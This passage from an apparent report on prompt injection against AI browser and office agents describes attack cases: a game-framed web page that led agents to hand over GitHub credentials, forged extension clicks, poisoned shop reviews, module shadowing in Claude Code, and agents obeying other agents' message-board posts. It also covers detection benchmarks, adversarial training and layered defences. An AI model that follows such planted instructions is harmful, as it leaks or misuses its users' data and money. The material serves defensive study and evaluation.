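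The Comet attack used direct instructions, but in June 2026 LayerX, a browser security vendor, reported an attack that first led the agent to treat its surroundings as a game. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle, based on the video game BioShock, that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. They asked five AI browsers and Claude for Chrome to solve it.

After the agents had learned to give wrong answers, the next step in the puzzle was to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. The address looked like part of the game but redirected to the user's private code on GitHub, where the user was logged in. All six agents copied login credentials from the code and gave them to the puzzle page. LayerX called the technique BioShocking.

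Jailbreaks often use fiction as a cover, as Anthropic found with Opus 5. But here the attacker supplied the fiction through a web page, and the user innocently asked the agent to play. Most of the vendor responses LayerX lists are discouraging.

| Product | Reported to vendor | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
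| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma browsers | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX reported the flaw to most vendors about eight months before publishing it, so current versions may behave differently. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the test shows that each product could fail but not how often. The credentials were in a plain text file in a test account, and the user had to ask the agent to play the game. A real attacker would need to know where the victim kept something valuable.

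LayerX recommends that a browser ask the user before it reads data from a logged-in account. A question about copying data from GitHub would look odd in the middle of a puzzle, so Dana could stop the attack without knowing how it worked.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 another security company, Manifold Security, reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome that doesn't involve deceiving the model. The extension has nine built-in tasks that it can start when a user clicks on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. The tasks include work in Gmail, Google Docs, Google Calendar and the sales program Salesforce.

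IT-Branschen explains that browsers set a property called Event.isTrusted to true for a real mouse click and false for one that a script generates. Claude for Chrome didn't check this property, so another extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could choose one of the nine tasks and forge the click that starts it, which took Manifold six lines of code.

An extension that Dana allows to run only on claude.ai can't open Dana's Gmail, but it can forge a click that gets Claude to open it. This is an ordinary, fixable confused deputy problem. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction would carry out the task, because Anthropic wrote the task and it appears to come from the user. The harm comes from how much Claude can access once it starts.

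The Hacker News specified that an extension must be able to run scripts on claude.ai to exploit the flaw, though Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, wrote that any extension the user installs could do so. The extension can't write its own instructions for Claude. By default, the user has to click an approval box before Claude acts, but if the user has chosen to let Claude act without asking, the task runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default and critical in that mode.

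Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* describes a similar, earlier flaw, found by LayerX, that let even an extension with no special permissions take control of Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic responded by limiting other extensions to the fixed set of tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the change restricted what other extensions could request but did not restrict which extensions could make requests.

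According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, Manifold reported the missing check on 21 May and found it still missing in the 7 July version, eight releases later. Malwarebytes reports that Anthropic closed Manifold's reports as resolved, while OffSeq says the company was tracking the flaw as part of a broader issue. Both may be true, since a company can close one report and keep working on the flaw under another.

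### Spotting planted instructions on a page

Checking who clicked can fix the flaw Manifold found, but it doesn't stop instructions planted in a web page. Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University built BrowseSafe to test whether software can spot them before they reach the agent. They assembled 14,719 realistic web pages, some with a planted instruction and some without. They added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, because ordinary websites contain many of them.

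BrowseSafe measures detection, so its scores don't show how often an attack would succeed. Recall is the share of attacked pages that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an attack. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 98% | 22% | 0.36 |
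| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93% | 79% | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 94% | 80% | 0.86 |
| BrowseSafe's own detector | 98% | 84% | 0.90 |

The detector that the researchers trained for this task performed best and took under a second per page, while Sonnet 4.5 took over 20 seconds. It still missed about one attack in six, and its F1 score fell to 0.79 when the attacks were in parts of the page that its training data didn't cover. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that the security company Lasso used standard techniques to get 36% of its attacks past the detector within hours.

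Across all the detectors, attacks in visible text were harder to find than hidden ones. Average accuracy was about 92% for instructions in hidden form fields and about 75% for those worked into an ordinary paragraph. Harmless lookalikes also lowered accuracy, from about 90% on pages with none to about 81% on pages with three.

The researchers wrote BrowseSafe's attacks with help from language models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) replaced most of them with real ones in *BrowseSafe++*. They started from pages that a working browser agent had read over about a year and kept 32,187 injections, rewriting the rest of each page to protect privacy. Adding attacks from the older set brought the total to 38,675 pages, each with a clean copy for comparison. The table gives results for pages supplied as HTML.

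| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test. False alarms matter a great deal in a browser because one task can involve many pages. If each clean page has a 14.3% chance of a false alarm, a task that visits 20 clean pages has about a 95% chance of at least one. With a 1.4% chance per page, that falls to about 25%. Most web pages may be easier to classify than the ones in this test, but a browser that stopped at every alarm from GPT-6 Astra would probably be unusable.

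A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attacked pages and, separately, check the same pages for injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also detected that injection in the separate check. Such a check can therefore help an agent even if the same model does the checking.

The researchers also tested repeated attacks, giving an automated attacker up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. After each failure, the attacker could revise the planted text based on what the agent had done. The next table covers five of the seven models they attacked. The last column counts only attacks meant to change something such as a file or a message, not those meant to change the agent's answer.

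| Model | Original injection worked | Worked after revision | Worked after revision, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The low rates in the first column fit the finding that instructions on the public web are mostly crude, but they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Each revised attack targeted a known task, and the attacker could watch the agent fail and start again. A real attacker may lack these advantages. They could practise on their own copy of a browser, but would still have to guess what the victim would ask. The test also left out the strongest current models, and these runs did not include a separate detector.

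### Attacks on shopping agents

A shopping agent reads reviews written by strangers and can spend the user's money. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench to test such agents in a simulated online shop. They let the attacker control only what a real reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions. The attacker tried to harm the user, a seller or the shop, for example by getting the agent to make an unwanted purchase, cancel an order or reveal an address.

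The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran each case three times on every pairing of two open-source agents (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) with two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for 3,168 simulated attacks. In 1,872 of these, the attacker planted text in the shop. The table covers only these indirect attacks. In the rest, the attacker altered the user's own request, and 77% to 92% of those attacks succeeded.

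| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% |

Changing the model made a large difference in NanoBrowser and almost none in BrowserUse, so testing a model alone can't show how safe a product built on it will be. About half of the attacks aimed at users succeeded, but only about 19% disrupted what the user had asked for. A user who got what they asked for might never check what else the agent had done.

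Attacks worked best when the attacker's goal was close to the user's request. Agents bought the promoted product 71% to 79% of the time when it was the kind the user wanted, and about 30% of the time when it came from another category. Attackers could also use images. In a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims to one product's image raised its share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%. A low customer rating reduced that share to 23%.

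Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these rates don't describe current shopping agents. The researchers argue that more capable agents could be more vulnerable, because the old ones sometimes failed before they reached the planted text. In one set of attacks, starting BrowserUse at the malicious review raised the success rate from 71% to 97%. Developers have also trained newer models to resist injections, so the rate today could be higher or lower.

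### What browser makers changed

Browser makers have responded partly by restricting what their agents can do. OpenAI released Atlas with a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's logins. A logged-out agent reading the Reddit comment would have found no open Gmail account, and LayerX's puzzle would have led to a login page. But an agent in this mode also can't do much of what people want from an AI browser, such as answering their mail. Brave had recommended keeping agents away from ordinary logged-in browsing, and *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* reports that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

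Another approach is to keep the agent off the most sensitive sites. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in 2025, it blocked the extension from certain categories of website, including financial services. Google instead requires the user's confirmation, which helps only if users read what they approve. Chrome's agent must ask before it opens sites from a list that includes banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password, according to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. It should also pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message. Perplexity now also asks for confirmation of sensitive actions in Comet and limits the agent's tools by default, according to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*.

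Chrome also has a version of the same-origin policy for its agent. For each task, a separate component decides which origins the agent may read and which it may also click or type on. That component doesn't receive the text of web pages, so planted instructions can't reach it directly. The design also blocks frames from unrelated sites from reaching the agent's model, which would prevent the accidental leaks seen in BrowserOS. Google started with a simpler version that didn't separate reading from writing. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's request, also without receiving the page's content.

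These checks should work well against an attack like the one on Comet, since summarising a Reddit page gives the agent no reason to open Gmail. They would do less against a forged click, because the forged task is to read the user's mail. A misleading review in a shop is also hard to catch, because the agent never leaves the site and buying the attacker's product fits the user's request. The confirmation screen would show Dana a product of the right kind, with no sign that a stranger had chosen it.

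## Training and filtering against injected instructions, and how well they hold

A confirmation screen gives little protection to a user who sees nothing wrong with the action it shows, so developers also try to prevent planted text from steering the agent. They train models not to follow instructions in outside text, and use programs that write attacks to make the training more demanding. They also add software around the model to scan incoming text and block suspicious actions. Published attack success rates have fallen considerably since 2025, but they depend heavily on who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

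### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. A model developer teaches the hierarchy by training the model on conversations in which two sources conflict and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked one. For example, the developer's message might limit the model to questions about cooking while the user tells it to drop the limit, or the user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an order to send an email. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI.

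Outside text is harder to handle because a model can't ignore every instruction it reads. If Dana asks the assistant to file expenses the way a colleague's email explains, it should follow the instructions in that email. The model has to judge how much authority Dana has given the email. Too much caution makes the model less useful. Zverev and colleagues found that their extra training made models ignore instructions they should have followed.

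The hierarchy also offers little protection when outside text arrives inside the user's own message. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in one situation, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the model's differences from Opus 5. One possible explanation is that a model trained to trust the user's message over tool output treats pasted text as the user's own instructions. This is a serious weakness in an office assistant, because people paste in contracts, emails and error messages without reading every line.

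### Training against an automated attacker

Training on conflicts between sources works best if the examples include attacks like the ones the model will meet, but people write these slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that writes them instead. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes how the target model responds and tries again. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which GPT-Red and a group of defending models learned at the same time by competing with each other.

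Each practice scenario defines what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. Requiring the defenders to finish the task keeps them from learning to refuse everything.

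By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because criminals could use the same capabilities.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by recreating scenarios from a public attack competition and targeting an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and human attackers found one in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, and a program can make far more than a person, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in attempts. The result still suggests that testing with human attackers alone can miss many weaknesses.

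GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, then used them against the live machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who can build or rent a good copy of a product can develop attacks in the same way without alerting the victim.

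The training clearly helped. An early version of GPT-Red found a new attack, called fake chain-of-thought, that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by its name, the attack probably uses text that imitates the model's private reasoning, much like the imitated roles in Ye and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce general ability.

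Indirect attacks still succeeded much more often than direct ones. GPT-Red's direct attacks worked against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks, about 75 times as high. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained with the same approach, the indirect rate fell to 0.21%.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

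Training changes how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction. Developers also add checks that don't depend on the model's judgement. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has comparable filters for incoming text and a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt.

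The two checks use different evidence. Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing Dana's assistant to forward messages about a bid. A probe might detect the instruction. If it is worded like ordinary office mail, as in EchoLeak, the probe may miss it, but the action classifier can still flag a call that sends mail to an unknown address when Dana asked only for a summary.

An attack has to get past both:

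P(passes both) = P(passes probe) × P(passes classifier, given that it passed the probe).

If the probe misses 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of those, 0.5% of attacks get through both. To match that on its own, the probe would have to cut its miss rate from 10% to 0.5%, which would probably cause many more false alarms.

The gain is smaller if the same attacks tend to fool both checks. If the classifier misses half of the attacks that get past the probe, 5% of all attacks get through instead of 0.5%. An invoice with altered bank details might fool both, because the email looks like any other invoice and the user asked for it to be paid.

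### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Defences can look much stronger than they are when tested only against a fixed set of known attacks, which is the simplest way to measure them. In *The attacker moves second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

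Fixed tests also stop being informative as models improve. Anthropic has retired one Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests for a similar reason. The system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered injection in one short section on known attacks against connectors, as VentureBeat pointed out. A good score on those attacks was weak evidence that the model could resist injections in web pages or code.

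An adaptive test lets the attacker learn from failures. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts on each scenario. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately generous, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with every try. The vending machine case shows that an attacker can make up for some of these disadvantages by practicing on a copy.

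A test with an adaptive attacker may not be adapted to the newest model. In the coding test, Shade developed its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then used Shade on the latest ones. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, with both models reasoning before they acted. If Opus 4.8 was one of the earlier models, some of that improvement may be due to the attacks having been developed against it. The computer-use test avoids this problem because Shade worked directly on the test cases, and its success rate fell by a similar amount, from 7.14% to 0.54%.

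### The Gray Swan competition

Public competitions bring in attackers whom no developer has chosen or trained. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large competition run by Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack agents through the emails, documents and code the agents read. The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, so the companies whose models people attacked also contributed to the study.

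Gray Swan and these partners then built a benchmark from a new round of 28 scenarios. The attackers' goals included stealing private data, destroying data, taking over a system and making unintended payments. The organisers kept 1,130 submitted attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic published these results in July 2026.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
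|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, so the comparison doesn't favour Claude in that respect. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but cautions that its result isn't directly comparable, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks. The test used a fixed set of strong attacks written for a range of models, so an attacker who worked on Opus 5 alone would probably do better than 2.0%.

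The three versions of GPT-5.6 rank differently on Gray Swan's attacks than in OpenAI's own test. Against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which OpenAI used, Luna was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Against Gray Swan's attacks, Luna was by far the weakest. GPT-Red had helped to train all three, so its attacks may mostly measure how well each model learned that attacker's habits. Results from an attacker the developer didn't train against are better evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar attackers.

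### What repeated attempts add

A planted instruction that fails once may succeed on the next try, so a rate for single attempts can make a model look safer than it is. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table compares this with testers' measurements. The rates for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan test, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

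| Model | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rates are always lower, because the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. If attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time in one scenario in five and never in the others, the average for a single attempt would be 3.1%, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 92% chance of success in a weak scenario and none in the others, an average of about 18%, which is close to the 20% measured for Sol. For Opus 5, the gap is small enough that rounding could explain part of it, since a rate reported as 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%.

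Shade's successful attacks were concentrated in certain scenarios. In the computer-use test, 15 of its 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 13.

An attacker therefore benefits from finding a weak situation and trying repeatedly there. A company can learn little from an average about the risk to its own assistant, which may work in one of the weak situations. VentureBeat gives an extreme example from February 2026. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts,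 or 57.1% with safeguards.

### Browser agents with and without safeguards

Anthropic's browser test is the main evidence that two layers of filtering can work much better than one. The company assembled 129 web environments that its models had not seen in training, with attacks written by professional testers. It chose environments where the agent would always encounter the planted text. Each attack had ten attempts, and software checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that does office work for the user. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before they acted.

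| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode's safeguards blocked nearly all the attacks that succeeded against the models alone. Mythos 5 on its own followed the planted instruction almost a third of the time, but no attack on it succeeded with auto mode on. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced successful attempts from about 400 to one. Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the probes and the action classifier in this test, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

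In the other tests, the probes were used alone and were much less effective. In coding, they lowered Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. In computer use, they lowered its success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and Shade succeeded in one more scenario with the probes on than without them. The browser result may have been better because the probes were combined with an action classifier, but the attacks and tasks also differed.

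A perfect score in 129 environments doesn't rule out failures in others. If a share q of all similar environments were vulnerable, the chance of drawing 129 at random and finding no vulnerable ones would be (1 − q)¹²⁹. That chance is still 5% when q is 2.3%, so about one environment in 43 could still be vulnerable. The test also doesn't measure resistance to kinds of attack that the professional testers didn't think of.

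Without safeguards, which model does better depends on the test. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser but worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. It also looked much weaker in Chen and colleagues' test, where the attacker could keep revising the planted text.

### A targeted attack on Claude Code

In August 2026, auto mode became the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode uses a classifier instead of asking the user to approve each action. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that training, input probes and a classifier together could reduce the success rate of unfamiliar indirect injections to approximately zero. As evidence, he cited a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode.

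Within weeks, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) tried to break the same combination in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The researcher asked the agent only to summarise a website, but the page led it to run the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The attack used module shadowing, in which a Python program loads the wrong file because it has the same name as a library the program needs. Neither saving such a file nor running an ordinary program necessarily looks dangerous, which may be why the classifier allowed both steps.

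The sample was too small to give a reliable rate, but an attack that works more than half the time can't be a rare accident. It is strong evidence that the commissioned test missed a weak spot. Trajectory Labs measured how the defence performed over a range of scenarios, while wunderwuzzi was free to look for a single chain of steps that worked, as criminals would be.

### GPT-6, Gemini 4 and a vendor's contrary results

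GPT-6 Astra is a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol in both OpenAI's own tests and outside ones. Gray Swan tested both models on an enlarged set of 1,810 attacks, including some from an April 2026 contest. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The rate against Sol was 20.0% on the smaller set, so the new attacks are probably harder to resist, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

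The improvement is about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks and about eighteenfold on GPT-Red's. This is expected if training against an attacker helps most against that attacker's methods but also helps against others.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would take orders from other agents. During a browsing task, the models could reach a simulated message board with posts that urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate doesn't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

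PromptArmor, the security company that found the flaw in Superhuman's email assistant, reports much higher attack success rates against the best Claude models than Anthropic does. Its *FrontierBreach* test starts from tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Software then adds attacks modelled on ones the company's researchers found in real products. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and tampering with systems. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, with the company's 95% margins of error.

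| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Opus 5 is too large to be due to chance, but Astra's could be. PromptArmor says that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks and advertises its attack success rates as the highest, so it has a strong incentive to choose attacks that work, which makes the rates a poor guide to ordinary risk. They are still useful evidence that the strongest models are not immune, because one successful attack is enough to show this.

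Long tasks may also explain some of the difference from Gray Swan's results. An agent that reads many files over an hour has more chances to encounter a planted instruction, and an instruction that fits the work is harder to recognise. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, which may have affected some models more than others.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writing the same month, also expected no complete fix. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

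Seven months later, some observers drew a different conclusion from Anthropic's perfect browser score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, but notes that the attack success rate reaches zero only with auto mode on. The security writer Bruce Schneier used a more modest headline, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

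Pessimists argue from how language models work, and their argument applies to any text an attacker might write. No benchmark can refute it, because a benchmark contains only attacks that somebody has thought of. But the argument doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, and it would hold even if only one in a million did. Optimists rely on measurements of particular products, tasks and attackers. In those tests, a model with two filters withstood nearly everything that hired testers tried, while Opus 4.8 without safeguards did much worse.

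The evidence supports the warnings from OpenAI and David C. that defences cannot be guaranteed to hold. The attack on Claude Code got through the same layers of defence that had previously let no attacks through in testing, and FrontierBreach recorded successful attacks on every leading model it tested. But attackers can expect much less success now than when those warnings were made. Crude instructions of the kind that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web should rarely succeed against the best-protected products.

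Even a low average success rate can mean thousands of successful attacks on a product with millions of users. All users share the same model and filters, so an email that works on one mailbox will probably work on many others. Suppose an attacker sends a million users a message that succeeds half the time in one common situation, and 1% of them are in that situation when it arrives. The attack succeeds in 5,000 mailboxes, though its average success rate is only 0.5%. The developer can block the message for everyone at once, but only after someone notices it.

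## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Since training and filtering can't stop every attack, many designers assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and they restrict what it can do when that happens. Ordinary software enforces the restrictions, so an attacker can't get around them just by rewording the instruction.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Most assistants have far more access than their task requires, which breaks the principle of least privilege. McKerchar points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that a deceived agent follows planted instructions with the user's own privileges, which in an office may cover years of mail and thousands of files. To summarise the morning's mail, Dana's assistant has to read today's messages, but it doesn't need to search older ones, send anything or change the calendar. If Dana's company withholds those permissions,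 the stranger's instruction to forward messages about the bid fails even if the model tries to follow it.

An assistant that does many tasks needs more flexible limits. Progent, a system from 2025, checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, so it can let an agent send mail only to certain addresses. A language model drafts the rules and ordinary software applies them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the model that drafts the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though its milder wording may also have made the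 agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
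- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's version, which concerns only data theft, so the rule also covers deleted files and unwanted payments. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. The table applies the rule to a mail assistant.

| What the designer restricts | How the assistant changes | Main drawback |
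|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It ignores new customers, and a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real mail | It is useless to Dana |
| Outside actions | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Someone has to maintain the list or read the drafts |

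For most offices, only the last option is practical. Meta also lets an agent switch between combinations. For example, it can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A new session with an empty context window can use a different combination. But if the assistant loads a planted note from its memory, the new session isn't clean, so designers should treat memory as untrusted input too.

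### Separating decisions from untrusted text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), from several European universities and companies, describes six design patterns that go further. Its principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
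|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Use the user's own message to get the model to pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
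| Dual model | One model plans and never sees outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes up the results | Influence the first query, or plant text in the results |

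A fixed plan can still be dangerous if its steps are powerful. If an agent's plan is only to find and move files, planted text might get it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. The planning model refers to outside text by a name, such as VAR1, without seeing the text. If Dana asks the assistant to save a client's phone number, the planning model has the reading model find the number in the client's email and store it as VAR1. The planning model then writes a call to save VAR1 in Dana's contacts, and ordinary software fills in the number, much as a database fills in the values in a parameterised query.

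The value can still be wrong. If the planner writes a call to send a file to VAR1, an attacker who controls VAR1 receives the file, even though the planner never read the attacker's email.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a dual-model design with checks on where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

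1. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to extract or summarise something, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
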